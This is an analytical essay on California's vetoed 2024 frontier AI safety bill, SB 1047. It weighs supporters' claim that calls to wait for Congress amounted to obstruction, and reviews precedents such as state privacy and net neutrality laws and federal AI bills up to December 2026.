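# The SB 1047 supporters' argument that waiting for Congress amounted to obstruction

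## The bill, the calls to leave it to Congress, and the supporters' reply

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, or SB 1047, was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the companies building the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the Legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. It would have been the first law of its kind in the country, and some opponents objected to a single state writing it. They argued that Congress should set the rules for frontier models, the largest and most capable models of their time. Supporters answered that Congress was not going to act, so asking California to wait was effectively the same as blocking the bill. A few supporters also said that people were asking California to wait in order to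 block it.

### What the bill required

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The Assembly passed it on 28 August, though published counts of that vote differ. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislative records, lists 48 members in favour by name, with 16 against and 15 not voting. Wiener's office announced 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, while KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* gives 41 to 16. The Senate then approved the Assembly's changes by 29 to 9, according to Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, though this figure deserves some caution because the office's Assembly count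 differs from the other two.

*Guide to SB 1047*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI writer who supported the bill, is a good clause-by-clause guide to the August text in plain language. Nearly all of the bill applied only to developers of models that took more than $100 million of computing and more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and to anyone who spent more than $10 million (and enough computing) on further training of such a model.

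SB 1047 would have required a covered developer to write a safety plan before training began, publish a redacted copy and follow the plan. The plan had to include tests for whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have had to be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control, which excluded copies that other people had downloaded. From 2026 it would have needed a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have given legal protection to employees who reported dangers.

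The legal standard was "reasonable care", the ordinary test in American negligence law. California's attorney general could seek fines of up to 10 percent of the training cost for a first violation and 30 percent after that, but only once the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat. Before then, the attorney general could only ask a court to order a fix. These limits came from amendments in mid-August, which Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* attributes to aggressive industry feedback. The amendments also removed the criminal penalties and a planned state regulator for AI. So some of the letters below concern a tougher bill than the one Newsom vetoed.

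### Who wanted Congress to do it

OpenAI's main argument was that regulation of frontier models should "be shaped and implemented at the federal level", as its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters, and that the people who understand them work in federal agencies. If states hired from the same small pool, he argued, expertise would be spread more thinly everywhere. He also said that choices about open models are tied to export controls and investment rules, which federal authorities manage best. Finally, he argued that a "patchwork" of state laws, the opponents' word for differing rules that a company must obey all at once, would hold back American developers.

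Kwon did see a role for the states on deepfakes, hiring bias and the building of data centres. He also named three bills in Congress that OpenAI backed. By his description, they dealt with a federal safety institute, research computing and education, and none imposed a duty on developers.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose and the senior minority member of the House committee with jurisdiction over AI, is a harder case because the federal argument entered her letters late. Her first letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), is dated 7 August. She thought the science of AI testing was too young to support legal duties, and that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes while discrimination and deepfakes were already hurting people. She also worried that companies would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for what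 others did with them, and that some would leave the state. She asked the legislature to put the bill aside "for further study and consideration", but she did not ask California to wait for Congress.

Eight days later she and seven other California House Democrats (Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) urged Newsom to veto the bill, a step into state politics that Government Technology called "admittedly unusual". Roll Call (2024) quotes their view that it was unreasonable to expect developers of open-source software to control what users do. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) later recounted the group's federal proposal, which was to guard against AI-assisted weapons with federal rules on the physical tools needed to make them. It was not a federal version of SB 1047, because it would regulate laboratory equipment and materials rather than the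 models.

Lofgren and Eshoo explicitly asked California to leave the issue to Congress in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, after the bill was amended. They welcomed several of the changes but wrote that AI was one of the subjects on which states "should defer to the federal legislative efforts". They seem to have known how that would sound coming from Californians, because they reminded the speaker that they had fought off federal attempts to override the state's privacy laws and its clean-air exemptions. They argued that AI was different because the federal interest was larger and only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries. They added that someone in another state could release a model openly and Californians could download it. Even in this letter, they spent far more space on objections about evidence, open source and competition than on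 the federal argument.

On the day of the veto, Lofgren called the bill's subject "an issue that should be handled at the federal level" and said Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill*, 2024).

She may have disliked the bill on its merits and added reasons as the fight went on. That would explain the sequence at least as well as a search for a better excuse. If deferring to Congress had been a pretext from the start, she would presumably have raised it first.

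Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, objected to SB 1047 itself more than to state legislation on AI, though she is often listed among those who told California to wait. Mowshowitz reprinted her statement in full in his newsletter, TheZvi's *AI #78*. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", described Congress as still working out whether to legislate standards and which ones, and pointed to the House's bipartisan task force on AI. But she also sent readers to the other AI bills then before the California legislature, and she wanted legislation that would be "a model for the nation and the world".

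Many objections to the bill had little to do with Congress. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) carries a joint letter whose central complaint is that the bill regulated the development of models when it should have regulated their misuse. Newsom also accepted a role in regulating AI. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that he took seriously "the responsibility to regulate this industry", and he signed 17 other AI measures that year, according to a lawyer quoted by Roll Call. One ground he gave for the veto was that rules covering only the largest models might give the public a false sense of security.

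### The reply

Senator Scott Wiener had argued against waiting for Congress before most of these people called for doing so. When he introduced the bill, his office wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that "with Congress paralyzed" and President Biden's executive order on AI in doubt, California had an indispensable role to play.

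Three outside organisations co-sponsored the bill, which in California means that they formally backed it and helped to draft and promote it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks founded; Encode Justice, which young activists started as teenagers; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group listed in Wiener's release as Economic Security California. According to the sympathetic blog Astral Codex Ten, this last group contributed the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill was also meant to set up.

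Wiener made the case at length in his answer to Lofgren's first letter, although she had not yet made the point he was rebutting. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks. It had produced nothing on data privacy or net neutrality, he argued, and California had stepped in on both. He was courteous, and credited Lofgren with working against "massive institutional headwinds". He repeated the argument to Fortune (2024) later that month, and was still making it in February 2026, during the fight over federal attempts to block state AI laws (Route Fifty, *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption*, 2026).

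The word "obstruct" comes from Sunny Gandhi, then Encode Justice's vice president for political affairs, who wrote an open letter to Pelosi and the eight House members the week after their letter to Newsom. In *Setting the Record Straight*, he expressed surprise that federal lawmakers who were themselves "mired in gridlock" over AI rules would try to "obstruct" a state's efforts. He told them that if they thought a state was the wrong body to do this, they should put their energy into a federal law aimed at the same risks, since "the mechanism of federal preemption exists precisely for this purpose."

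Preemption is Congress's power to override state law. A valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole field. Gandhi's point depends on Congress keeping this power even if California acts first, so that a state law passed in 2024 would stand only until Congress chose to displace it. According to Axios, Wiener said he would support a strong federal law that displaced California's. Mowshowitz conceded more, agreeing that a federal law would ideally be better. He despaired of getting one through Congress any time soon, but was content for it to replace SB 1047 if he turned out to be wrong.

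Some prominent supporters made other arguments. Hendrycks's essay for TIME, *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People*, does not mention Congress. He based his case on what accidents do to industries. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators overhauled nuclear safety rules, costs rose, and by his account the industry stopped expanding for thirty years. He also cited social media, which 67 percent of its adult American users thought did mostly good in 2010, but which 64 percent of Americans later viewed negatively. He thought a light law now could spare AI a similar fall. This argument for acting early would apply equally to a federal bill. His colleague Nathan Calvin, quoted in Wiener's release, spoke of the state government's "essential role" and also did not mention Congress. Neither man accused anyone of obstruction in these texts.

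### What the reply needs in order to work

Put in order, the supporters' argument has three premises:

1. Congress will not pass binding safety rules for frontier models any time soon.
2. States may act first on technology and often have, and Congress can override them later.
3. Many of the people who ask for federal rules would resist the same rules if they came from Washington.

The first two premises, if true, support a charge of obstruction in effect, whatever the speaker's motives. On the first, a request to wait for Congress has no end date, so it leaves frontier models without binding rules of their own for as long as Congress does nothing. On the second, waiting achieves little, because Congress would keep all its power if California went ahead.

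Even this weaker charge assumes that SB 1047 was better than nothing, which Lofgren denied. If she was right about the state of the science and about open models, stopping the bill served the public, however slow Congress was. The supporters' reply therefore answers the objection that this was the federal government's job, but not her other objections. Calling the alternative "nothing" is also a slight exaggeration. As Mowshowitz himself kept stressing, negligence law already applied to AI developers, and the big companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House.

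A different accusation is that opponents obstructed intentionally, either asking for federal rules because they expected none or intending to fight those too. The first two premises don't establish this. Lofgren may have mistakenly believed that Congress was moving, and Kwon may have sincerely thought that bioweapons are a matter for federal agencies. Someone could even expect nothing from Congress for years and still accept the delay because they believe a state has no business in weapons policy. To show that opponents wanted no rules, and not just that their advice left none in place, supporters need the third premise. They need it separately for each opponent, because what is true of a technology company may be false of a member of Congress.

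Most supporters were careful about this when they addressed the House members. Wiener's letter makes only the weaker charge. Gandhi's wording is harsher, but he described the members' echoing of industry talking points as "intentional or unintentional" and acknowledged the institutional hurdles they faced. Mowshowitz replied to Lofgren's view that catastrophic risks were a federal matter by agreeing that it would be better if Congress stepped up, but he did not see it doing so. He was harsher on Pelosi, saying her statement gave no sign that she valued dealing with the risks at all. In the same post he quoted the journalist Garrison Lovely, who made the stronger charge that "Pelosi knows that federal AI regulations aren't happening any time soon" but offered no evidence there of what she knew.

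Supporters were blunter about the industry. Wiener told Lawfare (2024) that technology companies do not want regulation and that "that's why Congress has never enacted a data privacy law". Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, told Axios that AI companies "just don't want to face that accountability". Wiener's remark does concern federal law, though on privacy rather than AI, while Klein's would fit opposition to rules from any government. Mowshowitz thought that the fiercest opponents misrepresented the bill but were mostly open about wanting no government oversight. If he was right, they would certainly have fought a federal bill too, but they were hardly using Congress as an excuse.

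## The claim that Congress would not act

The argument's first premise is that Congress would not act, which supporters predicted as soon as the bill appeared. In February 2024 Wiener said he would be the first to cheer a strong federal law, "but I'm not holding my breath", according to The Washington Post's *California Lawmaker Unveils Landmark AI Bill* (2024). In KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, he said Congress had "not even come close" to passing one. Grace Gedye, an AI policy analyst at Consumer Reports, was one of the few to put a number on the wait, telling KQED that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable but that Congress could take "10 or 20 years".

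In August, Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most prominent AI researchers, also argued that California should not wait for Congress. He wrote in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* that he too would prefer federal rules, but that "Congress is gridlocked" and state action was therefore "indispensable" (Bengio, 2024). A week earlier, he and three other professors had said much the same in a letter to California's leaders, which they shared with TIME. The essay and letter shouldn't count as independent forecasts, since Bengio contributed to both and Wiener's office helped arrange the essay.

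Mowshowitz considered a federal law "first best" but called himself "a realist about Congress". He did not expect Congress to take similar action any time soon even if Kamala Harris won the presidency, and certainly not if Donald Trump did.

### The evidence in 2024

Wiener's August letter to Lofgren added the harms of social media to the list of issues on which Congress had failed to act, which already included data privacy and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike). Privacy is the best example because it shows how long the wait can be. California passed its privacy law in 2018, after years of debate in Congress, and six years later there was still no federal one. Wiener used the example again when OpenAI came out against the bill. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation*, he said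 that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed that law and Californians would have had no protection for their data.

Taken literally, his line that Congress has passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks is wrong. In 2015 Congress passed a Cybersecurity Act that, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, lets companies share information about threats without worrying about antitrust law. Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026) says the information-sharing part has been successful for a decade. In 2018 Congress removed some of the legal immunity of websites that facilitate sex trafficking, and in 2022 it passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which put tens of billions of dollars into making semiconductors.

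The line is more accurate if "major" means a law that requires technology companies to take general precautions to protect the public. The 2015 law covers voluntary sharing, the 2022 law mostly provides funding, and the 2018 law deals with one kind of crime. The closest federal example may be the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which passed when people still used floppy disks.

A subtler problem is that Wiener's three examples are all cases where Congress failed to act. The TikTok ban, which he set aside as an exception, went from a House bill to the president's signature in under two months in the spring of 2024. Congress can evidently move fast when both parties see a threat from China. Kwon's letter presented frontier AI as a national security matter, and anyone who saw it that way had some reason to expect Congress to do better on AI than it had on privacy.

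The strongest evidence in 2024 that Congress would not act came from House Republicans. Steve Scalise, their majority leader, told Punchbowl News in June that he did not believe Congress should pass any AI regulations. He had just met the Republicans on the House's AI task force, and a source in the room said the party would not support a bill that set up new agencies. "Why would we want to cede ground to a country like China?" Scalise asked in remarks reported by Fox News. The majority leader largely decides which bills reach the House floor, so a federal version of SB 1047 had very little chance while Republicans held the House and Scalise held that view.

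In August, Garrison Lovely cited Scalise's position in Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. He also took the letter from the eight House Democrats as a sign that Democrats would probably have blocked binding federal rules too. The letter is weak evidence for that, since it had only eight signatories and was about a state bill. One of them, Scott Peters, co-sponsored a federal frontier AI bill in 2026.

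### From inaction to a duty

Wiener wrote in his letter to Lofgren that the pace of AI and the seriousness of the risks gave state legislators "a duty to use our authority to safeguard the public". This claim is necessary to the argument because a slow Congress does not by itself oblige California to act.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote *In Support of SB 1047* just after finishing two years' leave at OpenAI. He singled out the company's argument for federal regulation as an objection that needed an answer. Supporters, he wrote, agreed that the federal government should act but saw "essentially no chance of it anytime soon". He endorsed this response, arguing that people who care about solving a problem can't turn down an available improvement because they would prefer an ideal one that nobody is offering.

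OpenAI was comparing a state law with a federal law, but Aaronson thought the real choice was between a state law and no law. On that view, the forecast for Congress doesn't have to be very pessimistic. If Congress had a one-in-five chance of acting in any given year, the average wait would be five years, and a California law could apply until a federal law replaced it. But if Congress had been a few months from passing something, companies would have gone to the trouble of complying with a state law that was about to be replaced.

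The argument fails if the step is not positive, which was Lofgren's view of SB 1047, or if taking it makes the better one less likely. Supporters expected it to make the better one more likely. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation* said that a California law would press Washington to set standards and serve as a "backstop" until it did. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor, told KQED that it made little sense for individual states to regulate AI, but he saw the same pressure as the upside of letting them try. Neither had much evidence for this in 2024, but it is plausible, since companies that face several state laws have a reason to want a single federal one.

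### The federal efforts under way

Opponents denied that the federal government was idle. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom on 22 August that SB 1047 was "premature, and would duplicate the federal efforts". The claim of duplication is easy to check, because SB 1047 consisted mainly of duties on frontier developers, and a federal effort could duplicate it only by imposing similar duties.

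The House task force, which Pelosi had pointed to, imposed no obligations on developers. Its job was to write a report with recommendations, which it published in December 2024. The Senate's roadmap of May 2024 came from a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. It recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, along with a regulatory framework, according to the news digest *US House of Representatives unlikely to pass broad AI regulations this year* (2024). The roadmap was advice to Senate committees and did not bind developers.

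None of the three bills that OpenAI named would have required frontier developers to change anything. Kwon cited one of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act, as an example of bills "to regulate frontier AI models". That description is generous, because the federal AI Safety Institute that the bill backed set only voluntary standards. The bill lapsed along with the other two, the CREATE AI Act and the NSF AI Education Act, when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

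The nearest thing to a federal duty was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used emergency powers to make developers test powerful systems and share the results with the government. Wiener gave Biden "enormous credit" for it, but told Semafor that "an executive order has its limits" unless Congress put the standards into statute. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

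Opponents could have made a better reply, which Lofgren and OpenAI did not make, that the country already had a policy of leaving frontier AI alone for now and California was proposing to overrule it. "Gridlock" suggests a legislature that wants to act and can't, but Scalise did not want to act. A spokesman for Senator Mike Lee, a Republican with his own AI working group, said Scalise was right to resist "rushed, no doubt heavy-handed regulations", according to Axios' *AI regulation hits a wall in the House* (2024). The Los Angeles Times board partly conceded this when it called Congress "unable — or unwilling" to regulate big technology companies.

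This is a serious objection to the word "gridlock", but it does little to support waiting. Scalise led one party in one chamber, while the Senate's leader wanted a framework. If a refusal by either chamber counted as national policy, half of Congress could bind all fifty states without passing anything. The reply also contradicts Lofgren, who asked California to hold back on the ground that Congress was moving, and it would leave California with nothing to wait for.

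### What Congress did from late 2024 to December 2026

Some people blamed the stalemate of 2024 on the election. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported SB 1047, wrote of "election-year politicking" in its *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024). If the election was the cause, Congress should have done more in 2025. It did pass one notable AI law that year, the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them. The act does not address catastrophic risk, but it does mean that Scott Wiener's campaign exaggerated when it said in *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026) that Congress had done "absolutely nothing" to govern AI. A bill for federal oversight of frontier models was before Congress by October 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Bill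 before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, but it did not pass. Meanwhile, House Republicans had tried and failed to stop the states from regulating AI.

Congress produced much more in 2026. In June two members of the House task force, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large frontier developers to write and carry out plans for addressing risks before releasing new models, and to report critical safety incidents, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue and would have had licensed outside bodies audit them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House Democrats'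 commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have required large developers to register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly independent audit, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. All frontier developers would have had to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks. The Commerce Secretary could also have ordered a company to suspend a model, even one used only internally, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* explains. The bill's safety plan requirement, yearly audits and power to stop dangerous models made it a real federal counterpart to SB 1047.

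But it did not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Senate had at least three AI bills in play, including the "kill switch" bill and a proposed ban on superintelligence, with no timetable for a vote on any of them. That same week, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter asking the Senate for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". All three of SB 1047's co-sponsors signed it, including Encode Justice, now called Encode AI, so two years after the veto they were asking Congress for the kind of rules that the bill's opponents had said Congress should write.

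By early December there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor.
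- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing law. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any use, internal or external. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three.

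On 4 December 2026, 26 months after Newsom's veto, none of them was law.

Supporters' forecast was therefore right for those two years, and Lofgren's statement that Congress was "moving" poorly predicted what it would finish. The supporters deserve only modest credit, because Congress enacts a few percent of the bills its members introduce, so a prediction that a bill won't pass is likely to be right on almost any subject. Mowshowitz's forecast for a Harris presidency remains untested.

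They were less right about the mood in Washington. Scalise's position in June 2024 suggested that Congress would not even consider binding rules, but within two years Republicans were publicly backing them. By December the Trump administration was also in effect requiring approval before release, according to Hashim and colleagues, and had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. So people who expected action from "the federal level" in general were closer to right than those who expected it from Congress, although a later president could drop these measures as easily as Trump dropped Biden's.

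Two years of inaction are not enough to tell whether the full wait would have been three years or Gedye's twenty. It is also unclear what Congress would have done if Newsom had signed the bill, since a strict California law might have led companies to lobby Congress sooner. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If the new Congress passed it in its first month, those provisions would take effect in July 2028, three and a half years after SB 1047 would have come into force.

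## The claim that states lead and Congress can override them later

The second premise was that California had often regulated technology before Congress did, and that Congress could replace a California law it disliked. In September 2023, Wiener published an outline of what became SB 1047 as SB 294. His office cited the state's 2018 net neutrality law, which he had also written, as a precedent in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener called the veto a missed chance for California to "once again lead on innovative tech regulation", as it had on net neutrality and data privacy (*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

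### What happened after the 2018 laws

The California Consumer Privacy Act gave residents the right to see the personal data a business holds on them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. The legislature passed it in about a week in June 2018, largely so that a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, would withdraw a ballot measure on the same subject. The act took effect in January 2020, and voters strengthened it that November. Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law, but more than a dozen other states had comprehensive ones by the time *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) surveyed the field.

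Privacy was a good example for Wiener to use against OpenAI, because no federal law gave Californians the general rights in the 2018 state act. But he overstated it when he said that without the act they would have had "no protection whatsoever". Federal law already covered medical records and children's data, and California had required companies to disclose data breaches since 2003.

The industry had predicted that the privacy act would drive companies out of California, but in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) Wiener said this had not happened. Oracle, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Tesla announced moves to Texas in 2020 and 2021, but moving would not have freed them from the act, which applies to Californians' data wherever a company has its headquarters. SB 1047 would likewise have applied to any covered developer that did business in the state.

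That answers Lofgren's worry, repeated in OpenAI's letter, that companies would incorporate elsewhere. Her other worry, that they would "simply not release models in California", is harder to dismiss. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal models out of the European Union because of unclear regulation there. Gandhi thought that abandoning the world's fifth-largest economy was "not a sensible business calculation". He was probably right about companies that sell access to their models, but this is less clear for companies that give them away.

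The net neutrality law had a more difficult start. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the federal rules in December 2017 and tried to stop states from writing their own. California's law, signed in September 2018, barred internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic and from charging websites for priority. The Justice Department sued the same day, and California held off enforcement until a federal judge refused to block the law in 2021. In Congress, the House voted in 2019 to restore the federal rules, but the Senate never took up the bill. The commission restored them in 2024 and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, but California's law remained in place throughout.

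Internet providers stayed in California, as companies with physical networks tend to. But in 2021 AT&T ended a programme that let companies pay to exempt their content from customers' data limits. California's law banned the programme in the state, and AT&T ended it nationwide because it said it couldn't confine the change to California. Supporters could take this as proof that California's rules work, but it is also what opponents meant when they complained of one state setting policy for everyone.

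Pelosi did not make this complaint in 2018, when she supported California's net neutrality bill. In *Pelosi Statement on Agreement on California Net Neutrality Bill* (2018), she said, "Once again, California is proudly leading the way," and added that she was proud to join Wiener in the effort. She was defending protections that a federal agency had just removed, so her position didn't oblige her to support SB 1047, but it does suggest that she had no general objection to California regulating a national industry when Washington would not.

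### What acting first would have cost

Gandhi had reminded the House members that they could replace a California rule they disliked. His argument is easiest to see as four cases.

| | Congress later passes its own rules | Congress passes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **California acts** | SB 1047 applies until the federal law displaces it. Companies bear some compliance costs that they may not recover. | SB 1047 stays in force. |
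| **California waits** | Frontier models have no binding rules of their own until the federal law arrives. | Frontier models have no binding rules of their own at all. |

For anyone who thought SB 1047 did more good than harm, passing it was clearly better than waiting if Congress did nothing. If Congress did act, California would have gained some protection in the meantime, though some paperwork would have been wasted.

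Supporters expected Congress to be too gridlocked to pass AI rules, but counted on it to step in if California got the rules wrong. This is the claim's weak point, because a bill to preempt state law needs a House majority, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, just as a safety bill does. The more certain supporters were of gridlock, the less reassurance they could offer that Congress would correct California's mistakes. They could partly answer this objection, because California's own legislature could amend a bad law. A bill that only blocked state laws might also attract lawmakers who would never vote for new duties on companies.

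Car emissions rules show that Congress can overrule California, but that doing so can take a long time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new vehicles in 1967 but let California apply for an exemption. In 2025, Congress cancelled the federal approvals behind some of the state's strictest rules. CCJ's *11 governors, CARB take action following Senate vote restricting state-level emissions standards* reported that California's attorney general announced a lawsuit and a group of governors formed a coalition in response. This example makes Gandhi's argument look stronger than it is, because Congress used a fast procedure for cancelling federal agency decisions, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate and would not work against an ordinary state law.

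Companies can spend a lot complying with a state law before Congress overrides it. An assessment commissioned by California's Justice Department put the initial cost of complying with the state's privacy act at up to $55 billion. SB 1047 would have cost far less in total because it covered a handful of developers, and much of what it required was testing they had already promised to do. If a federal law had then required similar plans and audits, much of their compliance work would have carried over.

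Conflicting state laws worry companies more. Two laws strictly conflict only when a company cannot obey both, which is rare. Usually one state requires more than another, and the company follows the stricter rule everywhere or keeps separate procedures. Either approach costs money, and each additional state with its own law adds to the cost. SB 1047 alone would not have created a patchwork of state laws, but supporters who praised California for leading presumably hoped that other states would follow.

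### The 2022 privacy bill

A state law can also make a federal law harder to pass by creating a constituency that wants to keep the state law. Congress came close to testing this in 2022 with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The bill would have limited the data companies could collect and overridden most of California's privacy act and similar laws in other states. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it in July by 53 votes to 2.

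Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, both California Democrats, cast the two votes against the bill. Newsom and the state's new privacy agency also objected to losing the state law. Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, said in September that the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as California's laws, and it never reached the House floor.

This history complicates Wiener's favourite precedent. By 2022 California's law had an agency to enforce it, and voters had approved its expansion, so the state's members of Congress had good reason to defend it. But it wasn't clearly stronger than the federal bill, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center judged stronger in several respects. Californians may therefore have helped to deny the rest of the country protections that California already had.

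The bill might have died anyway. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed it for her own reasons. And California's law was one reason technology companies began asking for a federal privacy law after 2018, so it probably helped the bill get as far as it did. The episode supports a modest version of the objection: once a state has acted, a federal law has to satisfy that state's delegation as well as everyone else.

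SB 1047 would have given California less to defend against a federal override, since amendments had reduced the planned regulator to a nine-member board and some duties for an existing agency. Eshoo and Barragán were also among the eight House Democrats who asked Newsom to veto the bill. They could consistently hold that a state may protect its residents' data but should leave weapons risks to the federal government.

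### The case for federal rules even if Congress is slow

Some critics would have objected to SB 1047 however long Congress took. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, policy researcher Dean Ball and law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024) argued that California's view of the right balance between risk and benefit may not be the country's. Most of the AI labs are in California, where most Americans cannot vote. Ball and Rozenshtein thought "states are the wrong level to make these decisions", and did not insist that fears of catastrophe were wrong. They also suspected that Congress had left frontier models unregulated on purpose, since the Senate's roadmap gave regulating them low priority and neither presidential candidate was calling for it.

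They wanted Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop models, while leaving states free to regulate uses such as hiring. That would rule out state licences, mandatory state safety standards, and most liability under state law for what users do with a model. They did not necessarily oppose such laws at the federal level, but their proposal did not depend on Congress passing any. They wrote that preemption would "give all of us the time we need" to debate the questions, so they saw a period without new rules as part of the benefit.

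Ball and Rozenshtein had also answered Gandhi's point two months before he made it. They argued that Congress's power to preempt state law later was not enough, because AI companies decide on investments years in advance and even a short delay could do lasting damage. This is a good reason to be wary of a law that stops companies from building models, but a weaker reason to oppose the safety plans and audits in the bill that reached Newsom. Ball and Rozenshtein were writing in June, when the bill would still have created a new regulator and required developers to give assurances under oath.

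Their comparison with electrical outlets doesn't help them much, because uniform rules don't always need Congress. They said that states don't have different outlets because the standards are set nationally, but American outlets match mainly because industry agreed on a design and states and cities adopted a privately written model code.

Their point about representation is more serious, and Wiener's reply about companies leaving strengthens it. If SB 1047 covered everyone who did business in California, a company could not escape it by moving to Texas, and Texans would have no vote on rules that shaped the models they used. The best response is that inaction has the same problem. A pandemic that began with a model built in San Francisco would spread beyond California, and people elsewhere have no vote on how the labs manage that risk either. A legislature that represents 39 million people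 has a better claim than a company's board to decide until Congress does.

OpenAI and Lofgren relied more on national security. OpenAI's letter added that the telephone and the internet "are primarily regulated by the federal government", although states regulate them too, as California does with its net neutrality law. Wiener replied that testing models for catastrophic capabilities could only strengthen national security. He cited the support of Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Their support shows that some defence experts disagreed with OpenAI, but it doesn't explain how a state attorney general without classified intelligence would judge whether a company's precautions against bioweapons were reasonable. SB 1047 reduced that difficulty by making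 developers do the testing, but the attorney general would still have faced it in a court case.

Mowshowitz shared some of these doubts when the bill appeared. In *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, from February 2024, he wrote that he was "still generally against California trying to act like it is the federal government", even for a good cause. He thought the state could impose its will on the biggest companies for the time being, but not once AI became really dangerous. He feared a "trap" in which California set rules that a company with enough to gain could ignore, and Congress then never passed anything. He still thought the bill would do more good than harm. By August he firmly supported it, though in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* he called the preference for a federal law "one of the best real criticisms".

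### The veto and the state laws that followed

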